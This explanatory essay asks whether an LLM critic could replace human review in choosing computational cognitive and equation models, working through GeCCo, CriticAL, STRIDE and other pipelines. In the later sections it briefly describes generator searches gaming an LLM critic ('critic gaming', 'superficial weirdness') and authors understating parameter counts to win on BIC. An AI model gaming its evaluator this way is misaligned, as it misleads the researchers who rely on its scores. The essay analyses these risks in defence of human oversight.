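# Whether an LLM critic can replace human review in selecting scientific models

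## How language models generate scientific models, and where people judge them

A computational model is a scientific theory written precisely enough to run, as equations or a short program that turns observations into predictions. Researchers have traditionally written these models by hand. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can now write them as working code, and ordinary software can test dozens of them against data in a few hours. People still judge whether a model that matches the data is also simple enough, makes sense given what the field already knows, and has no mistakes in its code. Some researchers now propose giving part of that work to a second LLM, a critic, which would score each model against written criteria.

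Much of the work on this comes from cognitive science, which studies how people learn, remember and decide. Its models are small, often a page of code or less, and easy to follow.

### A model of someone playing slot machines

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain modelling with a gambling task. A participant chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and the participant has to find out which is which. According to an old theory, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, people keep a running estimate Q of what each machine is worth. After each play they move the estimate for that machine part of the way towards the reward r they just got:

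new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If the estimate stands at 0.5, the machine pays 1 and α is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.55. A second equation turns the estimates into choices:

P(machine 1) = exp(βQ₁) / [exp(βQ₁) + exp(βQ₂)]

β sets how closely the person's choices follow the estimates. At β = 0, the model gives each machine a 50% chance of being chosen. At β = 5, with estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, it predicts that the person will choose the machine with the higher estimate about 95% of the time.

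Fitting the model means searching for the α and β that make the participant's choices as probable as possible. This gives two numbers per person and a measure of how well the model fits with those values. The measure makes complicated models look better than they are. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person chose, which fits perfectly but explains nothing. To guard against this, researchers test the model on data held out from fitting, or use a score that penalises each free parameter, such as the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), where lower is better. Predictive fit is how closely a model's predictions match data, preferably held-out data.

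A bad model can still score well. Wilson and Collins retell a case from Palminteri and colleagues in which a simulated learner faces a task where the good option periodically turns bad. A model that only repeats its earlier choices fits the learner's data better than a model that responds to wins and losses, because the learner tends to repeat its choices. But when the repeating model plays the task on its own, it never switches when the good option turns bad, because it ignores rewards. Anyone who knows what the task is for would reject it despite its score.

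### The GeCCo pipeline

*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, introduces a pipeline called GeCCo (Guided generation of Computational Cognitive Models). An LLM acts as the generator, writing candidate models, meaning models that nobody has yet accepted.

The researchers first divide the data into three portions. They put some of the first portion into the prompt as plain text ("Trial 1", the options, the choice), along with a description of the task, formatting instructions, and a simple template model that mainly shows the syntax. The LLM is instructed to write Python functions that return the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choices, without dividing by zero or reusing ideas from earlier rounds. It generates three candidate models that differ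 in their assumptions and parameters. The researchers then use a standard optimiser to fit each model to the second portion, starting from 20 random points to avoid settling on parameter values that are only locally best, and compute its BIC. If the code crashes, the round starts again.

From the second round on, the prompt also includes the code of the best candidate so far and a list of the parameter names already used. This feedback does not include reasons why the other candidates did badly. After ten rounds, which produce thirty candidates in total, the team compares the candidate with the lowest BIC to the best published model on the third portion of the data. The team ran the procedure five times for each type of task, using no more than eight hours on four Nvidia A100 chips per task.

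The third portion is held out only from the search. The optimiser still fits each model's parameters to the participants in it before computing the score, so the final comparison relies on BIC's penalty to offset the better fit that surplus parameters allow.

Rmus and colleagues tried three open LLMs as generators: Llama 3.1 70B, a version of it trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5 72B. All three are weak by the standards of late 2026, so current LLMs would probably do at least as well. The table gives the mean BIC of the best generated model and of the best model from the literature. Scores are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the exceedance probability, which is the probability that the generated model is the more prevalent explanation across participants.

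| Domain | Best GeCCo model | Best published model | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | 39.40 | 51.97 | not given |
| Learning | 77.97 | 85.24 | 0.97 |
| Planning | 432.47 | 437.38 | 0.85 |
| Working memory | 267.25 | 275.2 | 0.99 |

The planning gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the fair reading is a tie. The decision-making result is the most impressive. Participants chose between two fictitious products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of known reliability. The published model infers a separate weight for each expert. GeCCo's winner replaces those four weights with the stated reliabilities and a single discount factor. Varying this factor moves the model between three strategies psychologists already knew: trust the best expert alone, weigh all four by reliability, or count them equally. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues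 (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, later arrived at an analogous model with a different system, AutoCog.

The team also compared its winning programs with Centaur, a large neural network trained to predict human behaviour and used here as a rough upper limit on how well that behaviour can be predicted. The small generated programs did better than Centaur in learning and working memory, and there was no statistically significant difference in decision making and planning.

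GeCCo is one of several systems that use LLMs to generate cognitive models. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, put an LLM inside an evolutionary search. For each of three species, it produced programs that outperformed the best existing models of a reward-learning task. The pipeline in *Modeling individual differences in learning and memory using large language models* generates a separate model for every participant. The number of models to read then grows with the number of people in the study, and human review starts to look like the slow step.

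### What people did in GeCCo

GeCCo's loop runs without human involvement, but people wrote the task descriptions, picked the published models to beat, chose BIC as the score and worked out how to check each winner. For planning, they looked at whether simulated players repeated their first move after a reward, and whether this depended on whether the reward had followed an unusual turn of events. Choosing this check required knowing that such a pattern is the classic signature of planning in this task.

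Rmus and colleagues also read the code. In one test, they generated artificial choices from a known rule, tallying, which counts the features on which each option is better. The LLM instead wrote a function that adds up the feature values. Its choices matched the true rule's perfectly on the test problems, so no measure of fit on those problems could have distinguished the two. Rmus and colleagues noticed that the rules make different choices when one feature runs on a larger scale than the others. They called the generated version an equally valid alternative, though a psychologist who wanted to know which rule people follow might disagree.

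The winning working-memory model needed a different sort of judgement. Psychologists usually explain the effect of having more to remember through a limited short-term store, but the generated model put much of the effect into the slow, reward-driven part of learning. Whether this was a discovery or a mistake could not be judged from the model's score. Rmus and colleagues argued for taking it seriously, citing earlier evidence that the brain's reward signals are weaker when there is little to remember.

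Human checking of this kind also has gaps. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) reran GeCCo on three tasks. On each task, GeCCo's final model passed the paper's validity checks in only three of five runs.

Putting GeCCo together with the advice in Wilson and Collins, the human work in such a pipeline comes to roughly this:

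- Setting up the search: the task description, the template, the data split, the score and the rival models.
- Reading the code, to see that it computes what its comments describe and does not use the answer it is supposed to predict.
- Checking that the parameters mean something. The usual test is to simulate data with known values and see whether fitting recovers them. A negative learning rate is a warning sign even if it improves the fit.
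- Running the winner as a simulated participant and comparing its behaviour with real people's.
- Asking whether the mechanism is believable, and whether some explanation outside the candidate set would do better. Model comparison only ranks the models somebody thought to include.
- Accepting or rejecting the result, and answering for it afterwards.

Together, these tasks make up human oversight, and physicists describe much the same ones. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) lists reviewing generated code, validating intermediate results against physics expectations, and making sure the statistical procedure matches the question. It also warns that checking a complex AI-written analysis can be as hard as writing one by hand.

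### The proposal for an LLM critic

Rmus and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributed by removing parts and rerunning the pipeline. Including feedback had the largest estimated effect, lowering BIC by 17.0 points, compared with 12.8 for the participants' data, 9.8 for the task description and 9.4 for the template. Each estimate has a standard error of about 2.3, so feedback may not contribute more than the data. Still, feedback had a large effect even though it contained only the leading program and a list of names.

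In their discussion of limitations, the authors suggest that another LLM could give richer feedback by commenting on candidates using criteria fixed in advance, "such as theoretical plausibility, parsimony, alternative hypotheses, or code quality". A theoretically plausible model agrees with what is already known about the system, and a parsimonious one explains the data with few parameters, assumptions or mechanisms. They write that this feedback "may further reduce the need for human oversight".

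Rmus and colleagues proposed the critic but did not build or test it. The ablation does not test it either, because the feedback reported which candidate had the best BIC, a number computed by ordinary code. An LLM's opinion about plausibility can be wrong in ways that a BIC calculation cannot. Some groups deliberately avoid relying on such opinions. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) contrasts systems that rely on an LLM referee with those that judge models by quantitative predictive fit, and places itself in the second group.

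### Reducing oversight and replacing it

The proposal is to "reduce" human work. A critic does this if it discards obvious failures, ranks the remaining candidates or points to a suspicious line of code, and a person then looks and decides. It replaces human work if a candidate can be accepted on the critic's verdict without anyone looking at it. Replacement requires much more evidence, because a person who makes the final decision can still catch a bad model that the critic missed. But that person never sees a good model that the critic wrongly discarded, so even a critic that only filters needs to be tested on what it discards.

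In GeCCo, BIC already cuts thirty candidates to one, and people mostly study that one. A critic inside the loop would mainly add scrutiny where there is none now. Any saving in human work would come later, if fewer of the selected models turned out to be broken.

The same group (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a more ambitious critic in *Toward an automated science of the mind*. This LLM would score a whole cycle of research, from the experiment to the best explanation, and steer the next one. They write that this "does not eliminate the scientist" and call three human roles indispensable: choosing the questions, designing the languages and criteria that keep the search meaningful, and collecting rich human data. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that scientists steer between stretches of autonomous work, and reports a similar split between broad empirical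 execution and scientific judgement. None of these authors argues for removing people entirely.

### What replacement would require

The case for replacement is still worth stating in full, because a tool that helps reviewers can turn into a substitute for them without anyone deciding that it should. To conclude that a critic could accept models on its own, one would need four premises:

1. The criteria capture what reviewers look for.
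2. The critic applies them as reliably as reviewers do.
3. Its errors are sufficiently independent of the generator's.
4. Its reliability survives a search that optimises against it.

The first premise is that the written list of criteria is complete. If it isn't, even a perfect critic would fail. Rmus and colleagues name four criteria as examples, but these don't include running the winning model as a simulated participant. Wilson and Collins say that nobody should ever skip that step, and it exposes the model that ignores rewards. Adding the step to the list is easy, but it is harder to know what else reviewers notice and have never written down.

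For the second premise, the standard is what real reviewers achieve, which may not be very high. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats human oversight as one more verification stage "whose reliability must itself be established". *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three human annotators in assessing legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The LLMs agreed with one another far more than the humans did, yet the best of them correlated only weakly, at 0.33, with the humans' average score. The correlation may be weak partly because the humans disagreed, which makes their average a poor benchmark. Even so, the LLMs' agreement with one another was not evidence that they were right. The study was small, and its result may not carry over from law to scientific models. *Neither Valid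 nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines common assumptions behind the use of LLMs as judges, argues that their validity and reliability need to be assessed in context.

Independence matters because a second check helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. Suppose 10% of candidate models contain a serious error and the critic misses a fifth of these errors at random. Then 2% of all candidates get through with a serious error. But if the critic was trained on much the same text as the generator and tends to make the same mistakes, in the worst case it misses every error the generator makes, and the full 10% get through. Even a critic that catches nearly all the errors people plant in a test could miss all of these.

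The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook, because a critic can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still not satisfy it. If a critic wrongly approves 5% of bad candidates and its errors are independent, it has about a 79% chance of approving at least one of thirty bad candidates, which is as many candidates as one GeCCo run produces. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will then keep a wrongly approved one. Feedback makes this worse because it leads the generator to produce more candidates like those the critic rated highly, whether or not the ratings were justified. In their 2026 article, Jagadish and colleagues list "critic gaming" among the open problems, alongside norms for human oversight.

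## What an LLM critic does in a model search

An LLM critic can comment on candidate models before the generator writes the next ones, write tests that ordinary code runs on the data, score candidates to help decide which to keep, or suggest which experiment to run next. Researchers use the word "critic" for all four roles, but the harm a mistaken critic can do depends on the role, and evidence about one role is of little use in judging the others.

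### Comments that the generator reads

An early example is BoxLM, from *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024). It automates a cycle that statisticians call Box's loop: build a model, fit it, look for what it gets wrong, and build a better one. Each round has five steps:

1. The generator, a version of GPT-4 that can read plots, receives the data, a description of them and the best programs so far. It writes several candidate models.
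2. Standard software fits each candidate and estimates how well it would predict data points left out of the fitting.
3. The software simulates data from each fitted candidate and computes the mean and variance of the simulations.
4. A critic LLM receives the leading candidates, their scores, those means and variances, and the data. It writes a short text summing up the approaches so far and suggesting new ones.
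5. The text and the best candidates go into the generator's next prompt.

Only the numerical score determines which programs carry over, so a bad comment from the critic can waste a round but cannot get a bad model accepted.

BoxLM's models did about as well as models written by human experts on 9 of 12 data sets (the 12 were four real data sets and eight simulated variants). One failure was on counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura, which fell before they rose. BoxLM used logistic growth, the textbook model of a growing population, which cannot reproduce the early fall. When Li and colleagues removed every hint that the numbers were about birds, BoxLM fitted a polynomial instead and did better. The critic had the data and the simulated means, but its comments did not lead the search away from logistic growth. A critic with the same expectations as the generator may miss the generator's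 mistakes.

### Tests that run on the data

BoxLM's critic always received the same two statistics, the mean and the variance. Its designers listed this as a limitation, and in their next system, *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), the LLM chooses what to check. CriticAL is based on the posterior predictive check, a standard statistical method for testing whether a fitted model generates data that resemble the real data.

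Suppose a participant chooses 20 times between two slot machines and picks each one ten times, but in long stretches, so that 15 of the 19 later choices repeat the one before. A candidate model treats every choice as independent, with a fixed preference p for machine 1. To check it:

1. Fit the model. Starting with no opinion about p, the ten-ten split gives a range of plausible values centred on 0.5.
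2. Draw a value of p from that range and simulate 20 choices. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Pick a test statistic T, which is any number computed from a data set. Here T is the count of repeats.
4. Find the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data:

p-value ≈ (number of simulations with T(simulated) ≥ T(real)) / (number of simulations)

About 27 of the 1,000 simulations would contain 15 or more repeats, so the p-value is about 0.027. The model rarely produces that many repeats, which suggests it lacks something that makes people repeat themselves.

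The result depends heavily on the choice of T. If T is the number of times the participant chose machine 1, the p-value is about 0.56 and the model looks fine. The model would almost always look fine on this T, because the fitting used the same number to estimate p. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) gives this double use of the data as the main reason posterior predictive checks are conservative, meaning they tend to miss real faults. A useful check needs a statistic that the fitting did not already match, and until recently choosing one took a human expert.

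BIC only ranks candidate models against one another. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) explains that posterior predictive p-values are meant for evaluating a model. A check that uses them can therefore fail every candidate.

In CriticAL, the LLM (GPT-4 Turbo) receives a description of the data set and the model's code, but not the data or the model's predictions. It writes test statistics as short Python functions. Ordinary code then runs each function on the simulated and the real data, computes the p-values, and multiplies each one by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 24 tests, a common number in these experiments, the correction raises the p-value of 0.027 from the slot-machine example to 0.65, which no longer counts as evidence. An LLM then turns each significant result into a comment for whoever revises the model.

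Li and colleagues first compared CriticAL with a plain LLM critic, which was given the data and a summary of the model's predictions and asked what was wrong. They simulated radon measurements that depended on uranium levels and the floor of the house, added two irrelevant columns, county and soil, and asked for criticism of a model that left out the floor. Five of CriticAL's twenty critiques passed the significance filter. Four were about the floor, and the fifth was correct that the model got the range of values wrong but didn't explain why. The plain critic recommended generic extensions, and an LLM revising the model on its advice often added every available column, including the irrelevant ones.

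A larger experiment measured error rates on sound models and on models with faults the researchers had planted, such as a bell curve fitted to data with many more extreme values. The false positive rate closely followed the chosen threshold, so a threshold of 5% rejected about 5% of sound models. At every false positive rate, the true positive rate was higher than that of standard tests on the mean and variance. The paper plots the true positive rate as a curve and doesn't give a single figure. For the bell curve, the LLM had proposed testing kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the extremes are, which a statistician would also have picked.

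The team then ran CriticAL on 36 pairs of real data sets and expert-written models. Two LLM judges preferred its critiques to the plain critic's about 97% of the time for transparency, 98% for fit to the specific model, and 76% for usefulness in revising it. Three PhD students who did not know which critic wrote each critique broadly agreed with the judges, though on only ten pairs. These ratings measure how good the criticism looks to a reader, so the next experiment, in which an LLM revised the expert models using CriticAL's output, matters more. The best revision beat the original by more than one standard error in 94% of cases and by more than two in 82%. Some of that gain comes from trying several revisions and keeping the best. A fairer comparison is with a critic that received only the model's code and no test results. CriticAL's revisions beat that critic's by more than two standard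 errors in 53% of cases and lost by more than two in 29%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 models, so the advantage is plausible but not large or certain.

### Scores inside the search

Equation discovery is the search for a compact formula that fits a set of measurements. Two equation discovery systems from 2026 do not include an LLM's opinion in the score, although this is the task where one would most expect it.

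Su, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, give the critic the job of proposing repairs. Code fits each candidate equation and computes its score:

score = 0.7 × [−log(NMSE)] − 0.3 × complexity

NMSE is the average squared error divided by the variance of the data, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Complexity is mostly a count of the parameters that affect the output. With these weights, adding a parameter improves the score only if it cuts the error by more than roughly 35%.

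If a candidate's score is above zero, there is a 40% chance that the critic examines it. The critic receives the equation, its fitted parameters and its score, and may ask only to remove a term, simplify one, or add one. A second LLM, the executor, writes up to four revised equations. Code screens these on a small part of the data, refits the best one or two in full, and keeps whichever of the original and the revision scores higher, so a bad edit only wastes computing time.

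Removing parts of the system shows how much the critic contributes. The table gives the share of predictions within 0.1% of the true value on two simulated oscillators, tested outside the range of the training data.

| Version of STRIDE | Oscillator 1 | Oscillator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% |
| Without critic and executor | 89.75% | 94.17% |
| With a simpler method of fitting parameters | 69.61% | 58.67% |

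The repairs help, but better curve fitting helps more. At a looser tolerance of 10%, the version without a critic scores 100% on both tasks. Su and colleagues tested on benchmarks with controlled data and caution that noisier real measurements may need additional validation by people who know the field.

In LLM-PySR, an LLM scores candidate equations, but fixed rules can override it. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One LLM chooses which variables and mathematical operations to allow, and PySR, a conventional search program, generates and fits the equations. A reviewer LLM scores each equation on fit, simplicity, interpretability and consistency with what the variables mean. Code then compares the equation with the best one so far on several measures of accuracy and labels it positive or negative.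 If the equation is not accurate enough, the label is negative however high the reviewer's score. The first LLM uses the labels to decide where to search in the next round.

At the start of a search, a candidate equation needs both good numerical results and a minimum score from the LLM, so the LLM can reject an equation but cannot approve one on its own. This prevents an overly generous LLM from passing equations with poor numerical results, but it doesn't prevent the LLM from rejecting a correct equation that looks strange.

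Xie and colleagues also tested a version in which the LLM's labels, rather than fixed rules, decided which equations survived. Across 74 physics equations, the fixed-rule version got 95.8% of predictions within 10% of the true value, and the LLM-decided version got 95.2%. The LLM-decided version had the lower average error, with an NMSE of 0.030 against 0.034. Xie and colleagues conclude that LLMs should not make this decision. The LLM did choose surprisingly badly on one oscillator problem, but the main benchmark was close to a tie. The LLM-decided version also skipped a final simplification step, so the selection method was not the only difference between the two. The benefit of having an LLM plan the search is clearer, since PySR alone reached 92.2%, with an NMSE of 0.104.

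Their theoretical argument leaves out a case that matters for scientific models, in which candidates score equally well. They describe the LLM's effect on selection as noise, defined as the gap in expected error between the equation it picks and the numerically best one. By that definition, choosing any other equation can only make the selection worse. This is reasonable when the goal is to predict well on equations with known answers. In GeCCo's tallying test, however, two different rules made identical choices, so numerical scores could not distinguish them. Some researchers do let a critic choose in such situations, as in a microscopy study discussed in the section on theoretical plausibility.

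### Guidance on the next experiment

A critic can also influence which data exist in the first place. The proposed critic that would score a whole cycle of research, mentioned earlier, also appears in *Can we automatize scientific discovery in the cognitive sciences?* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026), where its score stands for "interestingness". In the proposed cycle, an LLM invents an experiment, the Centaur network simulates the participants, and a system like GeCCo writes models of the simulated behaviour. The critic then scores the whole package on several dimensions:

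- how new the result is compared with what the system has already found
- how simple the best explanation is
- whether the behaviour shows a qualitative signature, meaning a distinctive pattern and not merely a better fit
- whether the result points to a principle that would carry over to other tasks.

The score steers the next experiment, and people would later test the highest-scoring discoveries on human participants.

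The established alternative is to calculate expected information gain, which is how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. For example, an experiment will probably separate two models if one predicts that 90% of people will choose option A and the other predicts 20%, but it won't if both predict 70%. Jagadish and colleagues object that this method favours experiments that tell models apart even when the difference is of no scientific interest, and that it drives the search towards odd corner cases.

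Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, used the calculation in Auto-Psych, a system that recruits real participants online. In one study, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random, and Auto-Psych chose the sequences by information gain. In each of three runs, it found a model that predicted people's answers much better than the models from the literature that it started with. It did so even though 453 of the 576 displays used the longest sequences allowed, which hints at the corner-case problem. Nobody has yet tested an interestingness critic against this approach.

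Jagadish and colleagues warn that the critic might reward "theatrical novelty", or that the system might learn to produce "superficial weirdness" because it scores well. They recommend against a single overall score and would combine novelty with robustness, parsimony, generalisation across tasks and populations, and the ability to explain several phenomena with one mechanism. This makes the score harder to inflate, but someone still has to decide how much weight each part gets. Centaur also simulates the participants, so a critic looking for surprises will favour experiments where its simulated behaviour is odd, including some where it is wrong about people.

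### Weighting candidates without a critic's opinion

ModelSMC selects models without a critic's judgement. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) treat the search as inferring how probable each model is given the data. The system keeps a population of candidate programs and repeats three steps.

1. **Resample.** When a few candidates hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones.
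2. **Propagate.** Leave each candidate as it is or, with some fixed probability, have an LLM write a new version of it.
3. **Weight.** Give each candidate a weight proportional to its marginal likelihood, which is the probability it assigns to the real data, averaged over all the parameter values considered plausible beforehand.

The averaging also tends to lower the weight of needlessly flexible models. A model with many adjustable parts can fit almost any data at some setting, but most of its settings fit badly and pull down the average.

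Wahl and colleagues tried this on recordings from neurons, starting from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic account of how neurons fire. Variants that added a particular slow potassium current ranked first in 9 of 10 runs. A researcher learns from this that the data support the slow current and that several choices of a second current remain open, which is more useful than one winning program. However, a simpler version that revised one model at a time, instead of a population, fitted the data better on all three of the paper's main problems.

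In ModelSMC, an LLM still writes comments that are used to revise each candidate, but they don't affect the candidates' weights. A rare test of the value of such comments compared three kinds of feedback on the neuron problem, with five runs each. The median misfit (lower is better) was 256.00 with the LLM's comments alone, 258.30 with numerical results alone, and 254.82 with both. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. On this problem, at least, the comments added little to the numerical results.

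Likelihood also has limitations. Wahl and colleagues have to estimate it from simulations, and a poor estimate will bias the weights. Even when it is calculated exactly, two models with identical predictions get the same likelihood. A mechanism's plausibility affects the outcome only through the LLM's tendency to write some kinds of model more often than others.

### Why a proposed test is easier to trust than a verdict

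Suppose a critic reports that a model of the slot-machine task fails to capture people's tendency to repeat their choices, and supplies a ten-line function that counts the repeats. Anyone can read the function, run it and get the same number. Without it, a researcher would have to trust the critic or redo the analysis. One of the PhD students who evaluated CriticAL said, "I liked seeing code I could immediately run and check".

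The bigger advantage is that the LLM's mistakes do less harm. A critic that issues verdicts can invent a fault that no later step will catch. When an LLM proposes a pointless test, the result is usually non-significant and the criticism is dropped. Even a bug in the function does limited damage, because the same faulty function runs on both the simulated and the real data, so the comparison remains fair. CriticAL's false positive rate therefore comes mostly from the statistics, and a weaker LLM would have had a similar rate but found fewer real faults.

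This protection depends on the LLM choosing its tests without seeing the data. If it saw the data, it could test whatever happened to look unusual, and the p-value would be meaningless. The same problem develops over many rounds, as the results of earlier tests influence later ones. The LLM can also misdescribe a sound test result in its written summary, which is what the generator reads.

A failed check also doesn't show what went wrong. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the model may be wrong or badly fitted, and that passing is not enough to validate a model. A model that passes 24 tests may still have a fault that the LLM did not think to test for. This kind of critic is therefore much better suited to finding faults than to approving models, which it would have to do to replace human review.

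Tests of this kind cannot measure many of the things reviewers care about. A posterior predictive check shows where a model departs from the data, and the natural response is to add something to the model. Auto-Psych's critic writes such tests, and the system's best model of the coin-flip judgements ended up with 17 parameters for the group plus 6 more for every participant, while the most complex model it started from had seven in total. Prystawski and colleagues removed pieces of their models and found that much of the complexity was necessary for a good fit, but a test of misfit cannot show whether the better fit is worth a theory of that size.

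## Parsimony

Scientists call a model parsimonious, or simple, when it has few free parameters, takes little space to write down, or makes few theoretical assumptions. A model can be simple in one of these ways and not in the others. In GeCCo's planning task, the published model combines two mental systems, one that repeats rewarded actions and one that plans ahead. The generated model has one system that learns at different rates from common and rare events. The two models effectively tied on BIC, but Rmus and colleagues describe the generated model as parsimonious because it does without the second system, a kind of simplicity that a parameter count does not capture.

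### Counting parameters

The Bayesian Information Criterion is

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of observations, ln is the natural logarithm, and L is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives the observed data at its best-fitting parameter values. The first term charges for parameters and the second rewards fit.

Suppose two models are fitted to the same 200 choices between two options. Model A has 3 parameters and a log-likelihood of −100, which means it gives the option the person chose a probability of about 61% on a typical trial. Model B has 5 parameters and a log-likelihood of −96, or about 62%. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower scores are better, adds ln 200, or about 5.3 points, for each parameter. B's two extra parameters raise its score by 10.6 points, but its better fit lowers it by only 8, twice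 the difference in log-likelihood, so A has the lower score.

| Model | k | ln L | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −100 | 215.9 | 206 |
| B | 5 | −96 | 218.5 | 202 |
| B with two fitted values typed in as constants | 3 | −96 | 207.9 | 198 |

The last row shows how an author can cheat by understating k. B's author fits all five parameters, then types two of the fitted values, say 0.37 and 0.82, into the program as constants. The mechanisms and predictions stay the same, but k falls to 3 and B wins by 8 points. Half the difference in BIC is roughly the logarithm of the odds between two models that started out equally probable, so the odds change from about 3.7 to 1 in favour of A to about 55 to 1 in favour of B. The BIC calculation uses whatever k is reported, so it cannot reveal the change. A person reading the code would see the unexplained constants and ask where they came from.

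A fixed number can be legitimate. If 0.37 came from an earlier experiment, the new data played no part in choosing it, so BIC correctly adds no penalty for it. The same is true of a constant that GeCCo's generator chose during the search, when the model is scored on the third portion of the data. A good score there is evidence that the model predicts well, although the theory still contains a number that nobody has explained.

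The Akaike Information Criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, adds 2 for each parameter, regardless of the size of the data set. B has the lower AIC even when its author counts parameters honestly. BIC approximates how probable the data are under the model as a whole, while AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source.

### Charging for the whole description

Minimum description length treats a model as a way to compress data. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a two-part message containing the model and whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the data exactly. The best model gives the shortest total message. The length of the second part is −ln L, measured in units of information called nats, which is 100 nats for A and 96 for B. In the first part, an equation with m symbols,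 s of them distinct, takes m ln s nats, plus extra nats for its numbers.

*Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in equation discovery, gives the code length in nats for a number θ recorded in steps of size Δ as ln(|θ|/Δ) + ln 2, where the ln 2 encodes the sign. To two decimal places, 0.37 takes 4.3 nats and 0.82 takes 5.1, for a total of 9.4, while B's better fit shortens the message by only 4. Writing the numbers into the program doesn't avoid the added length, since the receiver needs them either way.

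Penalizing digits, as description length does, also deals with models that have few parameters but can fit almost anything. The curve y = sin(θx) has one parameter, yet with enough digits in θ it can pass very close to almost any set of points between −1 and 1. BIC penalizes this curve for only one parameter, however many digits θ needs.

Researchers who search over programs usually use a cruder measure. *MOT-SR* (2026), an equation-discovery system, uses the length of the program's syntax tree, which the paper acknowledges is "language-dependent and syntax-dependent". *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses Halstead effort, a formula based on counts of operators and operands, to pick the simplest programs that fit well. Both measures count a constant as an element of the program, but 0.3729 adds no more to the score than 0.5.

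### Why a simpler model might be better

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended simplicity as a guide to prediction, using the theorem behind AIC. Fitting adjusts a model partly to the real pattern and partly to noise that will not recur, so the fitted log-likelihood overstates how well the model will fit new data. Under certain conditions the excess averages one unit per parameter, so the best estimate of predictive accuracy is ln L − k, which is −103 for A and −101 for B. The argument assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old, but not that nature is simple.

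Forster and Sober also recognised an extreme form of the hidden-constant problem, in which someone takes the best-fitting curve from a flexible family and declares it a model in its own right, with no free parameters. That model has the family's best fit but receives no penalty. The correction for free parameters works only if the family of curves was chosen before anyone looked at the data.

In later work, including his 2015 book *Ockham's Razors*, Sober argued that no single justification of simplicity covers every case. Sometimes a simpler theory makes the evidence more probable. For example, two nearly identical essays are more probable if they share a source than if two authors wrote them independently. Sometimes simplicity helps to estimate predictive accuracy. Where neither applies, a theory's simplicity is no reason to believe it. In the microscopy study discussed under theoretical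 plausibility, PySR selected a law that depended on voltage alone, and judging whether that law is believable requires physics.

There is some evidence that shorter programs predict better. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), an LLM wrote programs to predict what agents would do next, and higher accuracy was associated with shorter programs even though the scoring did not include length. But the comparison varied how many hypotheses the system generated, so a more thorough search may have made the programs both more accurate and shorter.

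An old objection to parsimony is that simplicity depends on the language of description. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before some date and blue otherwise. In English, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" because the definition of "grue" includes a date. The reverse is true in a language whose basic words are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". Desmond notes a mathematical version of the problem, in which tan(x) has a shorter description than sin(x)/cos(x) only if the allowed operations include tan. Counting x as a symbol, the m ln s formula gives 1.4 nats for tan(x) and 6.9 for sin(x)/cos(x). That difference is larger than the 4 nats by which B fits better than A.

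Researchers can limit the problem by fixing the language used to describe models before the search starts. An LLM critic has no such fixed language. Its training data probably includes thousands of descriptions of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, so it may rate that rule as simpler than an unfamiliar one of the same length.

### What a critic could add to the formula

Ordinary code can list every number in a program, but most are harmless, such as the 1 in 1 − p or a neutral starting value of 0.5. Recognising a suspicious one requires knowing what the number does, and an LLM can plausibly help with that. Code can then test the suspicion by turning the constant back into a free parameter, refitting the model and recomputing BIC. For model B, this restores the score of 218.5, and model A again scores better. If the refitted value is almost exactly 0.37, the constant probably came from these data.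 The rules of SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark discussed in the section on conflicting criteria, already forbid hidden degrees of freedom.

BIC does penalize duplicated mechanisms. Suppose someone adds a reward multiplier ρ to the slot-machine model, so that the estimate moves towards ρr instead of r. If the estimates start at zero, doubling ρ and halving β leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the data cannot determine both. Deleting ρ would lower BIC by 5.3 points in a set of 200 choices, but somebody has to propose the shorter model first. A critic can do that, and the redundancy can also be found with a correlation check like the one Kwon and colleagues apply to fitted parameters (see the section on code quality).

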